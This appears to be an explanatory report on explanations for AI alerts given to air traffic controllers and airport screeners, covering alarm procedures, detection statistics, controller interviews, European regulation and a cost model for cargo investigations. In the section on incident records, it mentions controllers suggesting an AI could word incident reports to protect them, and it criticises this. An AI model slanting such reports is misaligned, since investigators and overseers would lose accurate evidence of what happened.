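# Explaining AI Alerts to Air Traffic Controllers and Airport Security Screeners

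## What happens when an AI system alerts a controller or a screener

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart by giving pilots instructions, and airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of bags or cargo for prohibited items. Both use software that produces an alert, called an alarm in security screening, when it detects a possible risk. The software is sometimes wrong, so a person usually has to judge whether the danger is real and what to do about it, often within seconds. An explanation is information on the controller's or screener's screen about why the system produced that particular alert. It can help them catch the software's mistakes, but a bad explanation can make a mistake more convincing, and reading any explanation takes time.

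### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. Every flight in a sector follows clearances, which are the controller's permissions to fly a certain route or climb to a certain altitude. Suppose two airliners are on tracks that will cross. One is cruising at 35,000 feet, and the other is cleared to climb to 34,000 feet, but its crew mistakenly keeps climbing past that altitude.

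En route, away from the airports, the controller must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one airliner may pass straight over another with 1,000 feet between them. In *Radar Separation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the horizontal minimum at 5 miles below about 60,000 feet, 10 miles above that, and 3 miles in some designated areas with good surveillance. A conflict is a situation in which two aircraft are predicted to come closer than the required minimum.

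Short-term conflict alert is the standard tool for warning controllers that two aircraft may come too close. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation organisation, describe how it works. Radar and the aircraft's transponders supply position, speed and altitude. The software adds flight data, such as the altitude to which the controller cleared each aircraft, and the settings for that piece of airspace. It then projects both flights forward and checks the result against a set of rules. If the projection breaks the rules, an alert appears on the screen of the controller handling those aircraft, at most about two minutes before the predicted conflict. The guidelines require the alert to attract attention and identify the aircraft, but their numbered requirements do not include giving a reason for the alert.

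The controller must then assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. In this case, that means choosing a remedy, telling the climbing crew to descend, hearing the pilot read the instruction back, and watching the display until the aircraft responds. EUROCONTROL points out that whatever kept the controller from noticing the conflict may also keep them from seeing why the alert has gone off. A controller who is sure that the crew will level off at 34,000 feet can easily explain the alert as a mistake.

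This alert warns of a danger and leaves the remedy to the controller. An advisory also proposes an action, such as a turn that would resolve the conflict. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) presented eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) with a scenario in which an AI system detects a conflict in a busy sector at peak traffic. The system proposes to vector one aircraft (turn it onto a new heading) and change the altitude of the other.

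A controller can accept such advice, modify it so that the manoeuvre does not disrupt the next sector, or override it, perhaps because a single turn would be enough. Otherwise, the controller can ask a colleague or escalate the decision to a supervisor. An alert without advice contains no plan to modify, so the controller either acts on it or judges it unnecessary. In either case, if a pilot reports a manoeuvre ordered by the aircraft's own collision avoidance system, the controller must not try to change the flight path.

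EUROCONTROL also separates safety nets from decision support tools. A safety net such as short-term conflict alert exists only to catch dangers, and managers ignore it when they calculate how many flights a sector can take. A decision support tool should raise the whole operation's performance and may change how controllers work. Most advisories are decision support, although EUROCONTROL's definition allows a safety net to include advice on resolving the conflict.

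### A red frame on an X-ray image

Suppose a carton of consumer electronics is being screened before it goes into an aircraft's hold. An X-ray machine measures how much radiation each part of the carton absorbs. Software searches the resulting image for material that resembles an explosive, finds a dense block and draws a red frame around it. The frame shows the screener where the suspicious patch is, but not what about it triggered the alarm or whether it is a bomb or a stack of power banks.

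The procedure determines what the screener may do next. For cabin baggage, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) describe two stages in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. In primary screening, a screener inspects the image. If the bag looks suspicious, it goes to secondary screening, where another screener opens it or tests it for traces of explosives.

Airports can fit the machine's alarms into this process in two ways. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the first screener studies the image and decides whether the alarm is correct. Under automated decision, every item that sets off an alarm goes to further inspection, whatever the first screener thinks. Modern explosives detectors for cabin bags set off an alarm for 75–90% of real explosives and 6–20% of harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues note that some countries keep on-screen alarm resolution because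 inspecting so many false alarms can slow a checkpoint down.

The choice of procedure also determines how much an explanation could achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that a human overseer can correct or override an output, halt a process, flag a case or escalate a decision. They argue that the overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. A screener who resolves alarms on screen has the control, and an explanation might supply some of the understanding. Under automated decision, the first screener has no control over the alarm, so giving them an explanation changes nothing. An explanation could still help the colleague who opens the bag know where to look.

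Cargo screening follows the same broad sequence under worse conditions. A cabin bag is small and its owner is usually nearby, whereas a pallet may be taller than the person inspecting it. Uniting Aviation's *How next-generation CT technology is transforming cargo screening* reports that X-rays penetrate large containers poorly and that objects overlap in the flat images. Handlers therefore often break the load into smaller units and screen those, which has sometimes caused delays of more than 24 hours. The article comes from NUCTECH, which sells a pallet scanner, but slides from another manufacturer, Morpho Detection, also show pallets with whole regions that no useful X-ray signal gets through. More powerful machines help. ALERT's *Cargo Screening* (2014), a presentation from a US research centre on explosives, lists 140 to 160 kiloelectronvolts for machines that scan loose cargo and up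 to 6 million electronvolts for the largest imaging systems.

Some goods, such as medicine, frozen food and flowers, are not suitable for X-rays at all, according to FlightGlobal. It also describes a layered process in which an X-ray image shows the suspect area and staff then probe it for traces of explosives.

A shipment also differs in that it travels with a manifest and a declaration, which a screener can compare with the image. This helps only if the documents are accurate. The airlines' association IATA says in a statement in ATC News' *Cargo Screening Alone Cannot Solve Undeclared Dangerous Goods Risk* (2026) that some 80% of the dangerous-goods incidents it learned of in the first half of 2025 involved undeclared or hidden goods. IATA adds that cargo screening systems mainly look for explosives and other security threats. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a carton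 holds no undeclared lithium batteries.

Detection figures for cabin bags should not be applied to cargo. In *Air Cargo Security* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) make sure it collects all the necessary field data before approving explosives detectors for cargo.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

An alarm system can detect a threat, miss one, raise a false alarm, or correctly give no alarm. The table applies these four outcomes to 10,000 imaginary bags, ten of which hold a bomb, screened by a detector with plausible error rates.

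| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the bag (10 bags) | Hit: 8 | Miss: 2 |
| No bomb in the bag (9,990 bags) | False alarm: 999 | Correct rejection: 8,991 |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 999 out of 9,990, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a real threat, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Although this is a decent detector, only 8 of its 1,007 alarms are correct, about one in 126. Real bombs are far rarer than one bag in a thousand, which makes the share of correct alarms even smaller. Rarity also affects how well people detect threats.

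The same rates can describe the decisions of a person, or of the person and the machine together, so a hit rate means little unless the reader knows whose it is. There is also a trade-off between the two rates. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) point out in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* that a screener who calls every bag suspicious has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

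Researchers therefore combine the two into a measure of detection ability. The usual one is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In theory d′ stays the same when someone merely becomes readier to call bags suspicious. Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional screeners to do exactly that, and d′ fell. An alternative held steady:

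d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The number s accounts for bags with threats varying more in difficulty than harmless bags. It was 0.6 in that test and 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d<sub>a</sub> with s = 0.5 alongside d′. In a test that uses d′ alone, an explanation that only makes screeners more suspicious could appear to have damaged their skill.

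The table omits miscues, which are alarms that mark a harmless spot while a real prohibited item lies elsewhere in the image. For example, an explosives detector might frame a block of cheese in a bag with a knife in the side pocket. Under automated decision, the bag goes to secondary screening, where a second screener may find the knife. Under on-screen resolution, the first screener may look at the frame, correctly recognise the cheese, and clear the bag. Huegli and colleagues found that professional screeners missed more knives when miscues occurred.

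Compliance means acting on the system's alerts. Huegli and colleagues measure it as the share of alarms after which the screener declares a threat, whether or not the alarm was true, so high compliance is good or bad depending on whether the alarms are correct. Over-reliance is the harmful kind of compliance, in which a person follows the system when it is wrong and the available evidence would have shown the error. A screener who sends a bag for a bomb search because the system flagged cheese, although the cheese's shape is plain in the image, has over-relied on the alarm. If the image is ambiguous, sending the bag for a search is sensible caution. The opposite failure is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore the system after many false alarms.

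In air traffic control, EUROCONTROL also distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. An alert is false when nothing in the situation calls for attention, for instance because a radar reflection has created an aircraft that does not exist. A nuisance alert is correct under the rules but operationally inappropriate, as when the controller has already dealt with the conflict. *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns* (Kearney, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites 2016 figures for a control system in use in five European countries. Conflict alerts made up 61% of all alerts, and that figure included 12% false alerts. An explanation that pointed to the faulty radar track would expose a false alert but do little about a nuisance alert, where the data are sound and the controller has information the software lacks.

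### Explanation is different from transparency

Transparency is how far a system's internal workings are open to view, whether or not the operator can understand them, while an explanation has to make sense to the person who reads it. People often use the two words interchangeably, but Fennedy and colleagues give two examples that show the difference. A conflict detector that displays the workings of its neural network (a program that learns patterns from data) is transparent, but the workings are too complex for a controller to follow. Another detector's method is hidden, but it displays the message "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes", which a controller can understand at once and check against the radar picture.

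The example is good, but it also shows a weakness in this kind of explanation. The message describes the conflict but not how the software predicted it or whether the data were any good. A controller could understand the message perfectly and still not know when to distrust it. The screener's red frame conveys even less, because it marks a location without giving a reason.

### Which tools use machine learning today

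Conflict alerts for air traffic controllers mostly use rules rather than machine learning. The reference system in EUROCONTROL's technical guidance uses a linear prediction filter, which extends each aircraft's present motion in a straight line and tests the result against fixed thresholds. National systems vary in their details, but engineers write and tune the rules.

Machine learning has entered air traffic management through planning tools. In September 2026 the FAA launched one called SMART in the airspace around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART uses predictive AI to plan traffic hours, days or weeks ahead, that FAA staff are supposed to review its suggestions, and that its purpose is to cut delays, not to improve safety. It is used by traffic managers, who oversee the airspace as a whole. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic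 control mix?* (2026), the head of the company behind SMART stresses that controllers will still keep aircraft apart. AI advice on individual conflicts has so far come mainly from research projects, including the European TAPAS, ARTIMATION and MAHALO, which Fennedy and colleagues review. Much of the evidence about explanations for controllers therefore concerns prototypes.

Security screening is further along. Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) look for weapons and other banned objects using deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from many example images. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) had two developers on its approved list in July 2026, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. Frankfurt Airport uses the technology on more than 50 CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional image from many X-rays. Security staff there make the final decision, according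 to *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* by Fraport, the airport's operator. SeeTrue (2026) announced TSA certification in July and installations at several US airports. That same month, Maastricht Aachen Airport began using a scanner with self-learning algorithms on checked luggage, a world first according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT*.

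The accuracy of these detectors is harder to establish. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that outsiders have struggled to verify vendors' claims, and that training images are scarce for objects that seldom turn up in luggage, such as gun parts. Accuracy is a pressing concern because some airports may soon show screeners fewer images. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the approval covers "alarm-only" screening, in which operators skip the routine review of images, so no screener would see the image of a bag if the detector missed a knife in it.

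Cathay Cargo, a Hong Kong freight carrier, uses AI language analysis to compare descriptions of goods in cargo paperwork with trade-control lists. AviationPros' *Cathay Cargo Introduces AI-Assisted Screening for Trade Compliance* describes a single screen that shows staff why the system flagged a shipment and what they may need to do next. The carrier reports that staff now handle alerts sooner. But these employees are checking permits, and they have far more time to read an explanation than a controller with two aircraft converging.

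## Establishing who needs an explanation and when

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch et al., 2023) starts from the user's information need, which is the gap between what someone knows and what they need to know to reach a goal. A designer who starts by drawing a display has to guess what the controller or screener wants to know. The paper's literature review, done for the German Aerospace Center, found that developers want to know how a model works internally, while the people who use it at work want to know about its results and behaviour.

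To find that gap, the designer studies the job, asks the people who do it what they would want to know and when, builds a rough version and corrects it with them. If the designer skips the early steps, the later work can be wasted. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project in which controllers criticised three ways of explaining predicted take-off delays because none made clear why the factors shown mattered operationally.

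### What eight controllers asked for

Fennedy and colleagues therefore asked whether controllers need explanations and, if so, why. They recruited eight licensed controllers, two women and six men from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Three were also instructors. Each took part in a video session of 2 to 3.5 hours.

The sessions began with an interview about training, since controllers have spent years receiving explanations from other people. Their instructors paused the simulator when traffic became too complex, or talked while pointing at the radar screen. One participant said that written instructions would take too long in a fast-changing situation. Longer discussions came after the simulator session, when some trainees found it easier to take things in.

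The researchers then presented the controllers with the scenario of the busy sector and the AI system's proposed manoeuvres. They repeated it for each of 11 goals that a controller might have at that moment, adapted from a general framework for designing explainable AI. For each goal, the controllers said whether they would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain.

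| The controller's goal | Need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Document the decision in a report | All eight needed one |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | Seven needed one |
| Understand why two similar conflicts led to different advice | Six needed one |
| Learn new ways to resolve conflicts | Six needed one |
| Check that the advice is safe | Strong demand |
| Check for bias, such as a preference for dealing with higher aircraft first | Strong demand |
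| Resolve a disagreement with the advice | Four needed one |
| Modify the advice to suit the traffic | Four needed one |
| Consider the effect on another sector | Four needed one |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One needed one, two wanted it on request, five did not need one |
| Follow advice that matches their own assessment | One wanted it on request, seven did not need one |

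The answers about trust are surprising because researchers often recommend explanations to build trust. One controller reasoned that people who already distrust a system will also be sceptical of its explanations. Evidence that the system has usually been right may be more useful to a doubtful controller, and an explanation of one piece of advice cannot provide that.

Seven controllers understandably wanted no explanation when the advice matched their own plan, but agreement does not prove that the plan is safe. For example, a controller may assume that a climbing aircraft will level off at 34,000 feet, and the software's advice may be based on the same assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the advice will still look right, and the controller will have no reason to ask about it.

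Finally, the controllers ranked the goals by importance, with 1 as the most important. Checking safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, followed by deciding whether to trust the system at 3.25 and considering other sectors at 3.5. Reports and conversations with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5, although the demand for explanations was clearest for these two goals. One participant thought they were more suitable for managers.

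These results are compatible, because a task can require an explanation without being important to the person who does it. The question itself also accounted for some of the demand, since nobody can document the rationale for a decision without having one. Much of what the controllers wanted for reports was help with paperwork, such as automatic transcripts, visual playback and references to regulations. A designer who looked only at the demand might build a report-writing tool before a tool that helps controllers check whether advice is safe. The safety check is a better place to start, because the controllers wanted explanations for it and ranked it highest.

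The ranking is uncertain. Fennedy and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the controllers ranked some items consistently higher than others, and found no statistically significant difference (χ² = 16.05 with 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.098). If the controllers had no shared preferences, differences this large would still appear about one time in ten. With eight participants, the test could easily have missed a real preference. The controllers also responded to a described situation without reading any explanations, so their answers show what they expected to want.

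### Before, during or after the alert

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. EASA separates operational explainability, which serves people who work with the system, such as controllers and their room supervisors, from development and post-operational explainability. The latter serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need a much more detailed view of the model.

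Some explaining can happen before the shift begins. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what operators learn in training about how a system works, which they can later use to interpret its behaviour. This takes no time during an emergency, but operators cannot tell from general knowledge that today's radar track is faulty. One of Fennedy and colleagues' participants wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Short-term conflict alert gives at most about two minutes' warning of the conflict itself, so only a planning tool that looks further ahead could meet that request.

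An explanation that appears with the alert draws the controller's attention away from the traffic. EASA lists time-critical situations among those in which a real-time explanation has no benefit. This is reasonable for a paragraph-long explanation, but perhaps too strict for a few words that identify the aircraft in the wrong place. One controller suggested short messages giving the headings that would keep two aircraft apart, and said keywords would be enough.

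Another proposed a "Why?" button that would display a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. EASA also wants users to be able to request an explanation, or more detail about one. The button keeps the display uncluttered and lets the controller decide when there is time to read. However, it only helps a controller who realises there is something to ask about, and most of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice. A warning that the system is operating outside safe conditions should therefore appear without a click. EASA has a separate objective for such warnings, which must arrive early enough for the user to act.

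Other explanations can wait until the traffic has passed. The controllers wanted to see them during radar playback, attached to snapshots of the situation. Two participants said that learning from the AI, or comparing its advice on similar conflicts, mattered more after the operation than during it. One explained that creative solutions can make a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team.

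### Choosing the level of detail for a runway assistant

The EU-funded HAIKU project faced these choices when it designed an assistant for the control tower at Alicante in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the airport's single runway. A machine-learning model estimates when each arrival will land, and an optimisation program finds the sequence that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway as early as possible. If an arriving aircraft unexpectedly slows down, or a departing one starts its engines, the suggested order can change while the controller is working with it.

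*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan et al., 2025) describes how the project decided what to tell the controller. Construal level theory, which comes from psychology, holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. An event can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because it seems unlikely. McDermott and Folds had previously used the theory to arrange military information in six levels, from a headline to the complete data.

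The HAIKU team adapted this arrangement in five steps:

1. They analysed how controllers sequence aircraft and identified the moments when they need information.
2. They selected the AI outputs and explanations that a decision depends on.
3. They sorted the explanations into the six levels.
4. They decided which levels this job required and adjusted the amount of information and the reading time for each.
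5. They tried the design with controllers and removed levels that turned out to be unnecessary.

Four levels remained. The first is an overview of expected traffic. The second gives an aircraft's place in the sequence and a brief reason, which the controller can see by hovering over it. Clicking the sequence number opens the third level, which shows the data and steps behind a change. The fourth is a log of every change during the session, for debriefing, supervisors' reviews and training. Intended reading times range from under five seconds for the overview to between one and five minutes for the log.

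The brief reason at the second level is rather thin. After considering several versions, the team chose a phrase giving the time the aircraft is expected to use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, the text also names the other aircraft. The controller learns the new result but has to click to find out whether an arrival slowed down or a new departure joined the calculation. This may be a sensible compromise in heavy traffic, though the phrase is closer to a status message than an explanation.

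Construal level theory gives designers a reason to offer both summaries and details, but it can't determine the wording or which fact belongs in the summary. For that, Venditti and colleagues relied mostly on the task analysis and the controllers' feedback. They had tested the design only in early sessions with simple prototypes, and planned a session with a more realistic one for the end of 2025.

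### One conflict alert, three people

The table applies EASA's distinctions and the controllers' answers to the earlier imaginary case of two airliners on crossing tracks. It covers the moment when one climbs past its cleared altitude of 34,000 feet and the conflict alert goes off.

| Person | When they need the explanation | What they need to know | What to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | With the alert, and on request if there is time | Whether the danger is real, and which aircraft is in the wrong place | A label beside the climbing aircraft: "cleared 34,000, passing 34,300" |
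| Room supervisor | Once the aircraft are safely apart | What happened, and whether the controller needs relief or the alert system needs attention | A short timeline of the climb, the alert and the controller's instructions, with any similar alerts in other sectors |
| Incident investigator | Days or weeks later | How the aircraft, the software and the people each contributed | Time-stamped radar data, clearances, software settings and predictions, what the screen showed, and recordings of the controller's actions and radio calls |

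The controller's label is short because it addresses one likely mistake, believing that the crew will level off. It also gives figures the controller can compare with the radar display. A message that gave only the predicted loss of separation would repeat the alert.

The supervisor has more time, but the controller may be unable to give a clear account. One participant in Fennedy and colleagues' study said it is hard to articulate thoughts in a moment of shock and that the AI could offer an objective view. An automatic timeline could help both the supervisor and the controller if it distinguishes recorded events from the software's interpretation.

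EASA wants investigators to have a record detailed enough to reconstruct, in order, the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. Designers have to plan for this early, because nobody can recover data the system never stored. They should also keep the record separate from any report the AI helps to write. Two of the eight controllers said the AI could word a report to protect them. Official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but a report worded this way would still be poor evidence of what happened.

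Developers also need explanations, but rarely of a single alert. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for problems across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. If an alert is false, the controller needs to recognise that immediately, whereas a developer wants to know how often the same fault occurs.

### The European rules in late 2026

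In its guidance, EASA asks designers to establish whether each output that matters to the user's task needs an explanation. The explanation should help the recipient judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA expects no dedicated explanation for AI that leaves the user's work essentially unchanged, such as an AI-enhanced check of an aircraft's climb. It does expect one when AI supports the user's decisions in a new way, or detects and resolves conflicts. A conventional alert that uses a better prediction model might therefore need no new explanation, while a system that proposes a manoeuvre would need one.

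This guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal is supposed to connect them to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and a draft third issue of its guidance among its recent work, but did not mention a second.

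Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. This duty applies to air traffic control indirectly, through the Act's provision on civil aviation, which obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The provision took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force the same day, extended the Commission's obligation to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. Article 102 of the Act is a similar provision for airport security equipment.

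The Omnibus also changed which systems count as safety components. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this depends on the provider's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that AI that only assists users or optimises performance falls outside the definition, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A conflict alert clearly has a safety purpose. The provider of a runway assistant could argue that its product only improves efficiency, but a regulator might reply that a bad runway sequence can create danger.

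### What screeners might need

The controllers' answers are a poor guide to screeners' needs because a controller can compare an alert with flight data and a traffic plan, while a screener has an image of a bag someone else packed. EASA's open-ended list of people who need operational explanations includes aircrew, controllers, room supervisors and maintenance engineers, but not screeners.

The screening procedure suggests which explanations would help. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the first screener needs an explanation with the alarm, while the image is still open. It should help the screener tell an explosive from a block of cheese, for instance by showing which material properties triggered the alarm. Under automated decision, the colleague who searches the bag needs to know what the suspected item is and where it is in the bag. A checkpoint supervisor would benefit more from a later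 summary of which harmless items keep causing false alarms.

Screeners themselves might have other priorities. A designer could find out by adapting Fennedy and colleagues' method to ask what screeners need when an alarm looks false, when it seems correct, and when a colleague has to search the bag. Participants should work with real X-ray images, since their judgement depends on what they can see, and some alarms should be miscues. A screener who correctly recognises the cheese in the red frame may feel no need for an explanation and still miss the knife in the side pocket. Explaining in detail why the software flagged the cheese could make this worse by keeping the screener's attention on the wrong part of the bag.

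## Weighing the delay of an investigation against the time an explanation takes

A screener who gets an alarm can investigate the shipment or let it through. Investigating delays the shipment, usually over a false alarm, while letting it through risks missing a bomb. A simple decision model compares the delay with that risk. It also estimates the value of an explanation, which can then be weighed against the time it takes to read.

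### When to investigate

The model needs three numbers. The probability that the alert is true is p, the cost of the delay is D, and the cost of missing a real threat is M. Someone who investigates pays D whether or not there is a threat. Someone who carries on pays nothing if the alert is false and M if it is true, which averages out at p × M. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > D/M

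If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, investigating is worthwhile whenever more than one alert in 10,000 is true. So it can be right to search a carton even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

This threshold assumes that an investigation always finds the threat. If it finds only a share c of threats, the threshold rises to D/(c × M). For example, if a search misses half the bombs, an alarm must be twice as likely to be true to justify the search.

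An explanation has value in this model only if it can change what the person does. A screener who is going to open the carton anyway gains nothing by first reading why the alarm went off. Suppose instead that the screener checks the explanation against the image, investigates if it supports the alarm, and releases the carton if it doesn't. Let a be the share of true alarms that the explanation supports, b the share of false alarms that it supports, and R the cost of reading it. The average cost per alarm is then

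D × [p × a + (1 − p) × b] + M × p × (1 − a) + R

The total cost of showing the explanation includes the investigations that still take place and the real threats that the screener releases because the explanation looked unconvincing. The explanation also adds R to every alarm, including those where it does not change the screener's decision. It is worth showing if the total is lower than the cost of the best policy without it.

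### A cargo alarm with invented numbers

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, both within the ranges that Huegli and colleagues give for explosives detectors in cabin baggage. Cargo detectors may do better or worse. Suppose also that one carton in 10,000 contains a bomb, far more than in reality. Out of 10 million cartons, 1,000 hold bombs. The detector flags 750 of those and 699,930 harmless cartons, so a bomb causes only about one alarm in 930.

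That rounds to p = 0.001. Setting D = 1 and M = 10,000 makes one delay the unit of loss. The table compares four policies, leaving out the time spent reading explanations. In the last two, the explanation supports the alert in 20% of false alarms.

| Policy | Delay cost per alarm | Miss cost per alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every carton | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Investigate every alarm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
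| Investigate supported alarms only; explanation supports 95% of true alarms | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Investigate supported alarms only; explanation supports 85% of true alarms | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Without an explanation, the screener should investigate every alarm. If the delay of one investigation counts as 1, the better explanation lowers the average loss per alarm from 1 to about 0.70, so reading it is worthwhile if that takes less than 0.30 of the delay. However, the screener would also miss some bombs. Out of a million alarms, 1,000 are for real bombs, and the screener would let 50 of those through while avoiding roughly 800,000 pointless investigations. That is 5% of the threats the machine had caught, on top of the 25% it missed. This trade is worthwhile under the model, which is a reason to be careful with the model.

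The weaker explanation is worse than none. Following it costs 1.70 per alarm, so the screener should keep investigating every alarm, and any time spent reading the explanation is wasted.

When the better explanation doesn't support the alarm, about one in 16,000 cartons holds a bomb, which is below the threshold of one in 10,000. With the weaker explanation, the figure is about one in 5,300, so the screener can't safely let those cartons go. The risk equals the threshold when an explanation supports about 92% of true alarms.

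How well an explanation exposes false alarms matters much less than one might expect. An explanation that exposed every false alarm would still be worthless if it supported only 85% of the true ones. This makes explanations hard to test, because designers have plenty of false alarms but have to stage true ones. They would need about 200 true alarms just to measure a support rate of 95% to within three percentage points.

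### Disagreement about the cost of a miss

The result depends heavily on M, the number of times worse a miss is than a delay. M can't be looked up, and reasonable people's estimates of it could easily differ by more than the range that follows. The screener should act on the better explanation only if a miss is between about 210 and 16,000 times as bad as a delay. Below that range it is best to release every carton, and above it to investigate every alarm.

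Any estimate of the loss has to put a monetary value on deaths, but people disagree about whether to add grounded flights, lost trade and the public's fear of flying. The estimate also depends on the aircraft. A freighter may carry only a small crew, but a lot of cargo travels in the holds of passenger jets, and a carton that misses its freighter may be moved to a passenger flight.

The shipper pays for the delay, while passengers and crew bear most of the risk of a missed threat. In *Extended Security Control and Delay Propagation in Air Cargo Transport Operations*, Nowakowski and Ryczyński calculate the shipper's cost by multiplying the hours of delay by the value of the shipment's time, which includes tied-up capital, contractual penalties and the risk of lost sales. They had too little information about contracts to put a figure on this cost, and they give no figure for a missed threat.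 An analysis that used only the costs a freight company can document would favour releasing cartons.

Attackers can also change p by adapting, so it is not a fixed frequency like the chance of a machine part failing. If they learned what kind of packing makes a true alarm look unconvincing, the explanation would support a smaller share of true alarms, perhaps without anyone noticing.

These are good reasons for a regulator to forbid screeners to clear alarms themselves, as the automated decision procedure does. Otherwise each screener would have to choose a value for M, and their choices would differ. They would also see the queue every day but would probably never see a real bomb. In the invented example, a screener who handled 20 alarms a day would see a true one about every 47 working days, and real bombs are far rarer. A screener who wrongly released one would not find out in time to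 learn from it. Nobody can tell from such experience whether an explanation supports 95% of true alarms or 85%, and at 85% the blanket rule is the right policy anyway.

One drawback of the rule is that staff have to investigate every false alarm, and people who open hundreds of harmless cartons may become less thorough. If they start to miss bombs, the model's assumption about the investigation no longer holds. But the remedy could be a quicker or better search. For instance, a picture of where the suspicious block lies could save the inspector from unpacking the whole pallet.

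### How long suspicious cargo waits

Nowakowski and Ryczyński measured these delays from 2022 to 2024 at a regional terminal in southern Poland and a large international terminal in southern Europe. If a consignment failed its X-ray inspection, staff brought in a dog team, then tested it with chemical swabs and, if necessary, had a specialist open and search it by hand. The regional terminal sent 3–6% of shipments for these extra checks, with an average delay of 14–20 hours. The international terminal sent 12–15%, with an average delay of 84–95 hours.

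The table shows the averages for 2024, in rounded hours.

| Part of the delay | Regional terminal | International terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog inspection, including the wait for the team | 1 | 5 |
| Chemical test | 1 | 6 |
| Search by hand, including the wait for a specialist | 6 | 57 |
| Wait for a replacement flight | 6 | 18 |
| Total delay | 14 | 86 |

Much of the longest stage is spent waiting. The regional terminal could call a specialist when needed, but the international terminal's specialist came once a week, so a crate that needed opening just after a visit could wait up to seven days. Two of Nowakowski and Ryczyński's example shipments were 146 and 187 hours late. Another shipment, at the regional terminal, went through the dog and chemical checks and still caught its planned flight.

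With only two terminals, the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of terminal size or cargo type. The statistical comparison uses three yearly averages for each terminal, and the researchers call it illustrative. Still, a weekly visit is an obvious cause of week-long waits.

So D can vary widely between identical alarms. The day after the specialist's visit, an explanation that helps staff avoid opening a crate might save six days. Just before the next visit, it might save a few hours, or nothing if the crate would have caught its flight anyway.

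A minute of reading is short compared with an 86-hour delay, and in cargo the reliability of an explanation usually matters far more than its length. Still, in the invented example, 10,000 cartons produce about 700 alarms, so reading for one minute per alarm would take nearly 12 hours of screeners' time.

The terminal could also shorten the delay directly. Nowakowski and Ryczyński calculate that halving the hand-search time would reduce the international terminal's average delay from 86 to 57.5 hours. They recommend keeping specialists on call, which saves money if the value of the time saved exceeds the extra staff costs. They also recommend telling transport planners as soon as a consignment fails its X-ray. The planners can then look for another flight while the checks continue, without needing to know what the X-ray showed in the carton.

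Quicker inspections make explanations less valuable. If D in the cargo example falls from 1 to 0.5, investigating every alarm results in a loss of 0.50. Following the better explanation results in a loss of 0.60, because wrongly cleared threats do as much harm as before. The explanation that was worth having at the slow terminal is therefore no use at the faster one, at least for deciding which cartons to release.

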